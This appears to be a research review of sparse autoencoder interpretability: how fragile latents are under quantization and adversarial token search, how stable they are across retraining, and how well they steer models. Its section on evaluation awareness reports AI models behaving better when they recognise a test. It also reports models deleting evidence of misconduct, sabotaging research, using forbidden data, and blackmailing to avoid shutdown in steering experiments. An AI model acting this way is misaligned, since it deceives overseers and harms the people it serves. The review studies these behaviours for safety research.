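At 7 bits the model predicted text slightly better than before, yet nearly a fifth of the latents had degraded. At 6 bits perplexity had risen by only 4%, but about half of the latents no longer met the standard for survival. None were damaged, so their values were still related to the original ones. Such a latent's label might still be roughly right, but its sensitivity and false-positive rate would need to be measured again.

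The perplexity figures may be unreliable, because the uncompressed model's perplexity was 459, which is very high for a working model of this size. A second method, which gave the model more context, produced a perplexity of 46, which is still high, and found a 3% fall at 6 bits instead of a 4% rise. The model may not have been running under normal conditions, so the apparent improvement at 7 bits may not occur in practice. Duan also simulated the rounding with a simple method, and the methods companies use may do less harm.

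The pattern was weaker in Pythia 70M, the only other model tested. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by 2.3% and 13.7% of its latents degraded. But at 6 bits, its perplexity rose by 14.7%, so the usual perplexity check would have given some warning.

Strongly activating latents were much more likely to survive compression than weak ones. When Duan sorted the Gemma latents into four groups by their highest activation, 92% of the top group survived at 6 bits, compared with 5% of the bottom group. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern for paraphrases, where latents far above the cutoff rarely dropped out. After accounting for activation strength, Duan found that rare latents survived compression at least as well as common ones, so rarity alone is a poor guide to which latents are fragile.

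When Duan set the smallest 16% of Gemma's weights to zero instead of rounding the weights, perplexity rose about as much as it did with rounding to 6 bits, and largely the same latents failed to survive. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), an earlier study, asked whether interpretability tools trained on the original model remain valid after weights are removed. According to Duan, it found that rare latents survived better than frequent ones, and that a latent's survival did not necessarily predict how much it mattered to the model's behaviour.

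As with a changed token, a latent may change because of a real difference inside the model or only because it was close to its cutoff. Either way, a researcher who labelled the latents on the original model cannot assume that they work equally well in the released one.

### From average rates to the worst case

Ordinary changes cause some of the same failures as a deliberate search, but less often. The closest comparison covers only strong activations. Tian and colleagues found that latents failed on average 6% to 15% of the time on new texts resembling those that had activated them most strongly. Li and colleagues searched for a token to silence the most active latents on a text and succeeded in 23% to 34% of attempts. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and tests, and because the filtering by Tian and colleagues makes the latents look more reliable. Still,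 it suggests that strongly active latents are fairly dependable without an adversary and moderately vulnerable to one.

Weakly active latents are much less dependable, with or without an adversary. Many drop out after a paraphrase or a small loss of precision in the weights, and an adversarial search can silence nearly all of those that Li and colleagues selected from the lower ranks. For these latents, the adversarial result exaggerates a problem that already exists on natural text. Latents that depend on distant context may also be less dependable, but the filter in the main sensitivity study removed most of the evidence.

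An average over latents is weak evidence about any one of them. An average sensitivity of 0.9 could mean that every latent misses one text in ten, or that nine latents in ten never miss and the tenth never activates. Testing the specific latent helps, but ten texts are too few to support a safety claim, because a latent with a true sensitivity of only 0.75 would still activate on all ten about 6% of the time.

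More testing on natural text would estimate the average more precisely but would not reveal the worst case. A text of 20 tokens in a model with a vocabulary of 256,000 has about 5 million possible one-token replacements. If only one in 100,000 of these turned off a latent, about 50 would still do so. A tester who tried 1,000 random replacements would have a 99% chance of finding none of them, but an attacker needs only one and can use gradients to search for it.

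## The argument that fragility exposes an unreliable decomposition

If latents were the model's own units, they should change only when the model's internal state changes. In the adversarial experiments, most of the active latents changed while the model's state seemed to stay much the same. So the latents must be partly products of the SAE, and their labels reflect the SAE's training as well as the model. Li and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but their results are the natural starting point for the argument.

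The claim that the model's state stayed the same needs more support than their coarse probes provide. But even if the activation had hardly moved, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because an SAE's encoder and decoder can fail separately. The decoder directions, which make up the dictionary, might match the model's features exactly while the encoder, with its hard cutoff, detects them unreliably. A meaningless dictionary can also give robust readings. Suppose someone picks 1,000 random directions of length 1 and records how far the activation extends along each, with no cutoff. None of these numbers can change by more than the activation does, so the readings are robust even though the directions mean nothing. Robustness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good dictionary, and the argument needs evidence about the dictionary itself.

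### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody knows the correct dictionary for a real model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained SAEs of four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of activations) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching how the activations were made.

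In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Much of this gap arises because the feature frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarer half account for less than 1%, so an SAE that misses the rarer half loses almost nothing in reconstruction. By the same calculation, TopK's 43% would cover nearly 99% of occurrences if they were exactly the most common features. This is reassuring for studying common concepts, but the concepts that matter for safety are probably rare.

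Frequency can't be the whole explanation. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. The other designs found different directions that also reconstructed the activations fairly well. This is clear evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right dictionary.

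It is less clear how far the 7–9% applies to language models. The artificial activations had one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs in the team's main comparison on Gemma 2 2B used one active latent for every 14. Activations with fewer active features per dimension should be easier to decompose. But the artificial features appeared independently of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations in real models to make recovery harder.

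They also tried SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other designs. But when Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the same dataset with its recommended settings, nearly all scored between 0.56 and 0.79 on a similar measure. Recovery seems to depend heavily on the design and settings, so the 7–9% figure does not apply to SAEs in general.

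### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In the soft-frozen version, they can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the cutoffs and the decoder.

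These versions came close to the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on classifying texts with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts such as which country a city is in (0.73 against 0.72). They should have done badly if standard benchmarks measured whether an SAE had found real features. Some near-random latents also received convincing labels, such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

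These comparisons take the best random version for each test. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B are more mixed:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

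No random version did well on everything. The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one on editing but fell behind on probing, while the frozen-decoder SAE did the opposite. With five latents, the trained SAE misclassified 15% of texts and the best random version 20%. Across two models, three layers and several random versions, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So full training improves the dictionary, though by less than one would hope.

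The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within the permitted range of a given feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. But a latent can carry information about a feature without reaching it. Let u be the latent's starting direction and w the feature's. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles, so training can move the latent to

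d = 0.8u + 0.6w

which keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with u and has a similarity of 0.6 with w. A random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even a limit of 0.95 leaves room for a similarity of 0.31 with the feature, and under that limit the editing score was still 0.68, compared with about 0.55 when the decoder couldn't move at all. A small learned component may be doing much of the work.

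Both decoder versions also let the encoder learn when each latent should be active, so a latent's label can be accurate even if its decoder direction is random. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairest comparison for people who only read latents, and it did clearly worse than the trained SAE. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

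### How much the benchmarks can show

Chanin tested the benchmarks, first measuring how much scores vary for the same SAE. He ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary with different random seeds. A difference between two single runs is reliable only if it exceeds about 0.035 in one-latent probing or 0.016 in interpretability.

The probing gap of 0.03 between trained and random SAEs is below this threshold. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which lowers the threshold, but the gap wasn't significant in their own test either. The interpretability gap of 0.03 is above the threshold, so it may be real, although it comes from a single run and a somewhat different procedure.

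A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also checked scores against the true features of the 35 SAEs trained on artificial data. One popular benchmark, which measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained ones. Another, which removes latents to disrupt one classifier while sparing related ones, gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. Korznikov and colleagues used neither benchmark, but they did use one-latent probing, which did better. Its rank correlation with the true quality of the dictionary was between 0.48 and 0.70 for concepts the dictionary could represent. That is high enough to be useful for comparing SAEs that differ greatly, but it makes probing a poor way to compare similar ones. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only 7 of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish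 them.

If a benchmark easily misses differences in quality, a near-tie between trained and random SAEs is weak evidence that they are equally good, and the high scores that made SAEs look successful are weak evidence that their dictionaries are right. Korznikov and colleagues overlook the first point when they discuss TopK. Trained TopK SAEs didn't clearly beat their frozen versions on real activations, so the team suggests that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact. But if the benchmarks can't be used to determine whether a dictionary contains the right features, this result doesn't show that TopK's dictionary lacks them.

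### The same data, a different starting point

Retraining an SAE shows more directly whether its latents depend on the training process. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes 96 TopK dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. A latent counts as recurring in another dictionary if that dictionary has a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own is at least 0.7. On average, latents recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

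These shares depend on the setup. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of latents were shared between training runs. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share rose from 5% to 12% as k rose from 32 to 80, and training on ten times as much data reduced it only to about 8%. In a ReLU dictionary with about 62 active latents, just 0.3% were unstable, but the dictionary explained less of the variance than a TopK dictionary of similar sparsity.

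The decomposition argument's conclusion is right for the unstable latents, and it needs no adversarial evidence, because different starting weights would have produced different latents. However, these latents seem to matter least. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing a set of stable latents harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

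The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of the labels for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tro", while a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar phrases.

A latent that appears in every run could still be an artefact of the training method, which all the runs share. The team checked this by training SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labels still scored well, as in earlier work on untrained models, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Recurrence therefore seems to depend on something GPT-2 has learned, although this doesn't show that each stable latent matches a single feature.

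The unstable latents differed individually between runs, but they weren't arbitrary, because they lay in roughly the same subspace. The team reproduced this pattern with artificial features, of which 80 could point in any direction and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

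This is a plausible explanation for GPT-2, but the recurring subspace there has an effective size of about 60% of the model's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents. A subspace that large is too broad to label, so finding it again in each run does little to show what the model represents.

### The shape that each design presupposes

Latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained may still depend on its design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out which activations can make a latent active under each design. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent has a fixed cutoff, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active also depends on the values of the other latents, which allows more complicated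 boundaries. But TopK works best when concepts differ in direction and each needs the same number of latents.

The team tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. When one cluster lay close to the centre and no straight line could separate it from the rest, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified it with an F1 score of at most 0.5, compared with 1.0 for a cluster that a line could separate. In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if k was larger than the number of dimensions in which that cluster varied, so no single small k could suit all five.

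Hindupur and colleagues also built a design called SpaDE, which activates latents according to their distance from the activation. It isolated both kinds of cluster perfectly in the first test, but they had designed it to handle the properties they were testing, and they don't claim that it is the best choice in general. Their experiments on real networks used an image model and a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, so it is uncertain how much the design matters for large language models.

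If the choice of cutoff rule does matter, two SAE designs could produce different dictionaries from the same activations, and each design could reliably reproduce its own dictionary when retrained. Stability across seeds would then be weak evidence of which dictionary is closer to the model's own features. An SAE might also lack a latent for some concept because of the cutoff rule its designer chose.

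Flat boundaries could also contribute to adversarial fragility. A ReLU latent has no upper limit, so it will still fire on an activation vector far past the examples used to label it, even if the vector otherwise has little in common with them.

### Whether a good description has to be unique

Defenders of SAEs can accept much of this evidence but deny that it shows a fault. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that models represent many concepts as curves or surfaces, which several sets of latents can describe equally well. (Bhalla also worked on the adversarial study with Li.) In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and Fel's team found smooth, often curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly.

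A circle shows why such a concept has no unique dictionary. Suppose one dictionary has directions at 0°, 120° and 240° in the plane of the circle, and another has them at 60°, 180° and 300°. With the right weights, either can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly using at most two latents, so training favors neither. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the latents recur by the 0.7 standard.

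The circle can also produce fragile latents. Suppose a changed token moves the activation from 119° to 121°. In the first dictionary, the latents at 0° and 120° are active before the change and those at 120° and 240° after it, so one of the two active latents has been replaced. In the second dictionary, the latents at 60° and 180° are active throughout. The first dictionary's latents correctly show that the activation has moved, but the switch is abrupt because that dictionary has a boundary at 120°, where nothing special happens in the model.

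On this view, the decomposition argument's premise that latents are partly products of the SAE is true, but this isn't a failure, because a description can be accurate without being the only accurate one. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for groups of latents that together cover a curve or surface, and that the mismatch between latents and curved concepts doesn't by itself discredit SAEs.

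In practice, the SAEs the team studied were less tidy than the dictionaries in the example. They split some parts of a curve more finely than necessary and covered other parts several times. To find the groups, the team used statistics on which latents tend to be active together and which rarely are. This recovered the correct groups in artificial data. The team calls the approach unreliable for real models, because many latents respond to a mixture of things, but knows of nothing better.

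Some results from outside language models suggest that groups or roles can be more stable than single latents. *SALVE* (2025) reports that ten autoencoders trained on the same classifier learned different latents. Yet suppressing a class reduced the classifier's accuracy in almost the same way with each autoencoder, and the same classes were always the hardest to suppress. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), four separately trained dictionaries each contained a latent that filled the main role the researchers had identified, and it passed all their checks in three of the four. A secondary role passed all the checks in only one dictionary, so roles can also be unstable.

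The reply about groups defends the dictionary but undermines its most common use, since, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, researchers label, steer and intervene on individual latents. If the real unit is a group, then a latent labelled "deception" may cover only part of the concept, and it may be inactive only because a neighbouring latent is active instead. Researchers would have to identify the whole group, label it and measure its sensitivity before drawing conclusions from it.

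Korznikov and colleagues also doubt that SAEs can be defended by looking at groups of latents instead of single ones, since random versions performed fairly close to trained ones when a classifier could use five latents. But in five of their six comparisons, the gap was larger with five latents than with one, which slightly favours the view that training organises latents into useful groups. Five latents chosen for one classification task are also a poor test of whether a dictionary contains coherent groups.

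### Are the fragile latents the seed-dependent ones?

If fragility came from an arbitrary decomposition, the latents that an attacker can easily change should often be the ones that disappear when the autoencoder is retrained. No published study seems to have measured both properties for the same latents, so the evidence is indirect.

Unstable latents are active less often than stable ones, and Huang and colleagues found that rare latents often drop out when the text is paraphrased. Rarity doesn't clearly link these findings, though, because the two studies mean different things by "rare". Huang and colleagues used the word for latents active on 0.5% to 5% of activations and excluded rarer ones. The average latent in their dictionaries can be active at most about 1% of the time, so their rare latents include fairly typical ones. The unstable latents in GPT-2 were active on 0.18% of tokens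 on average, so most of them would probably have been too rare to include.

Both problems also grow with k. A larger k includes more low-scoring latents, and it may increase the number of equivalent dictionaries that training could produce. These effects could occur together without affecting the same latents.

Unstable latents might look fragile even when they are working correctly. Many respond to word fragments that a paraphrase may remove. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may track wording by design. This explanation applies less to the adversarial experiments, because Li and colleagues read the latents at the end of an instruction whose wording never changed.

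A rough calculation suggests that seed-dependent latents can't account for most of the adversarial effect. The GPT-2 dictionaries had 16,384 latents, of which about 1,600 were unstable. If each was active on 0.18% of tokens, only about 3 of the 64 active latents on a typical token were unstable. About 38 were stable, and the remaining 23 recurred in some runs but not others.

The untargeted search by Li and colleagues replaced roughly three-quarters of the list. In a list of 64, that would be 48 latents, and at least 22 of them would have to be stable even if the search removed all the unstable ones first. Li and colleagues attacked larger models with different dictionaries, so the exact numbers won't apply to their results. But unless unstable latents are far more active in those models, an attacker must be changing many latents that would reappear if someone retrained the SAE.

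Researchers could test this by running the adversarial search on one of the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries and comparing how often it changes stable and unstable latents. The compared latents would need similar margins, because stable latents more often have high activations, which might make them harder to silence whatever their origin. If unstable latents still changed more often, the arbitrary parts of the dictionary would be contributing to fragility. If the difference disappeared, the cutoff would be the better explanation, and fragility would be weak evidence about whether the dictionary is right.

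## What changing a latent shows that reading it does not

The cutoff that makes latents fragile belongs to the encoder, which researchers need in order to read a latent. They can also change a latent by steering, which means adding its decoder direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and seeing how the output changes. If d_i is the decoder direction of latent i and c is the strength, the steered activation is

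h′ = h + c · d_i

This formula has no score or cutoff. If a changed token moves h slightly, h′ moves by exactly the same amount, so a near-tie between two latents cannot alter the intervention.

Some kinds of steering use the encoder. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) encoded the activation, raised one latent's value and passed the decoder's output to the rest of the model. This discards the error term, and the other latents in the reconstruction can still flip. Setting a latent to zero also depends on the encoder, because it changes nothing if the encoder left the latent inactive.

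One problem with steering, even without the encoder, is that decoder directions overlap. In the earlier example with two latents, the directions were (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31), so adding 10 units of the first also moves the activation 9.5 units along the second. Steering with either latent therefore has nearly the same effect, and if they are labeled "fraud" and "bookkeeping", successful steering cannot show which label is right.

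High strengths also make small overlaps matter. At a strength of 40, an overlap of 0.1 with an unrelated direction adds 4 to the activation along that direction. Subtraction can also do more than switch a latent off. Subtracting 40 from a latent with a value of 5 gives −35, which the encoder never produces. Such an unnatural activation may also harm the model's other abilities. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), steering along random directions toward one task lowered average accuracy across 11 tasks by at least 8 points in every reported case.

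### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025, Anthropic reported steering experiments in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model. During safety tests, the model often remarked that the scenario looked like a test, and in those cases it rarely misbehaved. Anthropic wanted to know whether the good behaviour depended on the model recognising that it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness, even when the model didn't mention it.

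To find relevant latents, the team trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It ranked latents by how much their average activation had risen on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. A latent labelled "Fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of these tests. The top ten also included latents with no obvious connection to testing, such as one for colons after field names in structured data.

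The team chose four latents from these rankings, with labels about fake content, fiction, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. It found six more by less systematic methods, including one labelled "Living in a simulation or dream". None of the ten labels refers to tests of an AI model, so linking the latents to evaluation awareness was already an interpretation. The team also computed four directions without the SAE, each as the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real.

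The team then subtracted each direction at every token and repeated the tests. It tuned the strength by trial and error to get visible effects without garbling the output, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. The main test had 100 invented scenarios in which the model could, for example, delete evidence of its own misconduct. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made remarks about testing significantly less common, but the effect on misconduct varied:

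| Test | Remarks about testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4.

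The team also steered the model during automated audits, in which another model plays the user over many turns. Subtracting the "Fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one transcript, the steered model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use", even though it acknowledged that this violated the policy.

### What the control directions rule out

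To check whether any sufficiently strong push would make the model misbehave, the team steered with ten random latents from the same SAE, scaled to the same length as the others. These reduced remarks about testing by less and produced no misaligned actions in up to 1,000 responses, while the most effective direction produced 8 or 9 in 100. This difference is good evidence that the direction matters.

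The failure of ten random latents to cause misaligned actions is limited evidence that latents with this effect are rare. If a quarter of all latents could cause such actions, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the ten did. Most random latents also probably have little to do with the scenarios. Latents that are strongly active on the same prompts but have unrelated labels would be a stricter control.

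In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show how much the choice of control matters. They tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. Directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so the researchers adjusted the strength of each control until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the tested direction did. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect on sycophancy.

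Random directions are weak controls because they are almost at right angles to the real one. Luo and colleagues built 320 harder controls from the same pairs of contrasting examples as the real direction, randomly swapping the two sides of each pair. Four of these had a larger effect than the real direction, so it narrowly failed the test (p = 0.016 after correction, against a threshold of 0.01). All four had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the real direction. Across the 320 controls, those more similar to the real direction tended to have larger effects (rank correlation 0.94).

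Many neighbouring directions can therefore produce much of the same effect, so outperforming distant directions does not show that the labelled concept is responsible. Luo and colleagues did not test SAE latents, but the problem should apply to them too, because decoder directions can lie close together.

Random latents are probably a stricter control than random directions. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how models represent the assistant and other personas, found that 69% to 85% of random directions had no distinct effect, depending on the layer, compared with 21% to 26% of its selected latents. A few random directions did produce recognisable concepts, such as "Burdens".

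A replication by the UK AI Security Institute gives more reason for caution. The team steered the open-weight model GLM-5 in a scenario that gives it an incentive to commit blackmail. The details here come from an AI-generated news summary, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. One control direction, made from two sentences about placing a book on the bottom or the top shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a direction for evaluation awareness did. Steering toward "bottom" typically led to blackmail, while steering toward "top" led to frequent remarks about testing and no blackmail.

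These directions came from contrasting sentences, and the team applied them at all layers at once, so random latents in Claude Sonnet 4.5 may well have been more neutral. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real effects of evaluation awareness. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also supports a causal link, because steering the models' awareness of being tested changed safety behaviour in several open models, though the effects differed between models.

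### Fake content or a suspicious user?

Tim Hua, who was running similar experiments on other models, published a critique within days of the system card. He suspected that the "Fake or suspicious content" latent affects refusals without changing evaluation awareness. The latent might represent a general suspicion about the user, which might make the model refuse. Subtracting it would then make the model more compliant even if the model still recognised the test.

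The system card discusses a similar possibility, that a direction might combine evaluation awareness with a representation of good or bad behaviour. Anthropic thought this less likely because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour, and the texts that activate the latents do not suggest such concepts. For the latents, this argument relies on the same kind of evidence used to label them. It also does not address Hua's point that the suspicion and refusal directions could be at right angles, with a later layer reading the first and writing to the second.

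Hua's explanation fits the kind of misbehaviour seen in the automated audits, where the steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. He did not think this ruined the experiment, because he mainly wanted such tests to reveal unprompted pursuit of misaligned goals, which has less to do with refusals.

Hua also questioned whether the steered behaviour shows what the model would do in real use. Several directions eliminated all remarks about testing but led to different rates of misconduct, and the experiment does not show which rate matches real use. In his own work, Hua used a model trained to add type annotations to Python code during tests but not in real use, so the correct behaviour after steering was known in advance.

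When Hua later discussed a newer Claude model, a commenter objected that steering might remove the model's remarks about being tested by changing something else, such as its willingness to say controversial things. Hua replied that spoken and unspoken awareness probably decrease together, especially when the steering direction comes from contrasting prompts. That is plausible, but a drop in remarks is only indirect evidence that the model has stopped recognising the test.

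### Ranking latents by their estimated effect

Anthropic started with latents whose activity had changed during training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, at OpenAI, note that the latents that change most may not cause the behaviour of interest. They instead use attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular response. This needs only one model, as long as it can give both a bad response and an acceptable one to the same prompt.

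For each bad response, they ask how much less probable it would become if the activation's extent along a latent's decoder direction were set to its average over many prompts. Answering this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million latents, so they use an approximation:

δ_i,t = −(g_t · d_i) × ((h_t − h̄) · d_i)

h_t is the activation at token t of the prompt, and h̄ is the average activation. The gradient g_t measures how small changes to h_t would affect the loss, which is lower when the response is more probable. A latent gets a high score only if its direction is unusually strong in the activation and strengthening it would make the response more probable. The team averages the scores over the prompt, subtracts the score for the acceptable response, and averages the differences over many pairs.

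Suppose direction A is 2 units above its average, with a gradient of −0.2 for the bad response and −0.05 for the acceptable one. Its scores are 0.4 and 0.1, a difference of 0.3. Direction B is 10 units above its average, but its gradient is −0.01 for both responses, so both its scores are 0.1 and the difference is zero. Attribution therefore ranks A above B, the reverse of a ranking by activity.

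The method ignores the encoder, so a latent can rank highly even if its encoder score was just below the cutoff. Overlap is still a problem, because the method gives nearly the same score to two latents with nearly parallel directions. The approximation is also poor if the gradient changes much between the actual and average values.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of responses. They steered with each of the 100 highest-ranked latents, subtracting it from the misaligned model or adding it to an aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the new responses. For comparison, they steered with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models. Fewer of those changed the behaviour, and their average effect was smaller. They found the same using 148 pairs for a second model,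 which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

The same latent had the largest effect of any tested in both experiments. Adding it to the aligned models increased misalignment by 53% in the first and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second. But its label depends on whether one looks at the texts that most activate it or the responses it produces under steering. GPT-5 described the texts as long political arguments and emotional public commentary, and the responses as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. The team called it the "provocative" latent.

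Steering is strong evidence that this direction can cause misaligned responses. That does not make the latent's activity on a newspaper column a sign of misalignment. The label "misaligned intentions" would fit the steering results fairly well but misdescribe most of the texts that strongly activate the latent.

### Which latents steer well

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the company's early steering experiments as a way "to verify our feature interpretations". Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. This reasoning assumes that the effect of a latent's direction on the output usually matches what activates the latent.

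Arad and colleagues found that latents that respond to a concept in the input often do not make the model produce that concept when amplified. For each latent, they listed the 20 output tokens its decoder direction most favours. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the rank and probability of the list's best-placed token after the neutral words "In my experience,".

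Across 6,800 latents in two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores in late ones. One early latent was strongly active on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". Amplifying a late latent with an input score of zero produced fluent text about hair. The label "primary" is accurate for the first latent even though steering with it fails, so a failed intervention does not show that a label is wrong.

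Filtering out latents with low output scores raised the steering score on AxBench, a standard benchmark, from 0.293 to 0.546 out of 2 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Asking the model to include the concept scored 1.075. The filter's benefit may not generalize. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, selecting latents by descriptions of both their inputs and their effects beat the output-score filter by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%, which implies that the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter.

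Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared 90 SAEs on three models. They measured interpretability with the usual label score, and steering by whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. The rank correlation between the two was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65% of the time.

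The team then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved greatly, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B. But the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This result shows that an SAE's average label score poorly predicts how well its most powerful latents steer. It does not quite show that well-labelled latents steer no better than badly labelled ones, because the correlation compares whole SAEs, and Wang and colleagues used each SAE's original interpretability score instead of computing a new one for the selected latents. They also kept the best-scoring group of latents for each SAE, which may have added noise and weakened the correlation.

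In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give more direct evidence about individual latents. Using a cross-layer transcoder, a related kind of dictionary, they found two latents that both seemed to stand for "green". Both were active when they asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second latent connected to later latents for the numerical colour codes used in programming. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing this latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

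Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which could steer the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group, where a perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing would average 0.5. Given only the top-activating texts, it scored 0.457. Adding the tokens that each latent favours and its connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355. The groups were deliberately difficult, but the result shows that top-activating texts, the usual basis for a label, can be almost useless for identifying which of several similar latents affects the answer.

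The problem also arises in safety tests. Of several latents related to "desperation", only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 commit blackmail to avoid a shutdown when added. An auditor who tested one of the others instead might wrongly conclude that desperation has no effect on the model's behaviour.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that how closely other decoder directions surround a latent partly predicts how strongly it needs to be steered, with a rank correlation of up to 0.546 in absolute value. Using one strength for every latent, as in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, may therefore be too weak for some latents and too strong for others.

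### What a successful intervention establishes

If steering with a latent changes behaviour more than well-matched controls do, the model's later layers respond to that direction at that strength. This conclusion holds even if the latent's encoding is fragile. But the direction may not be one of the model's own features, since even near-random dictionaries did almost as well as trained ones on some editing tests.

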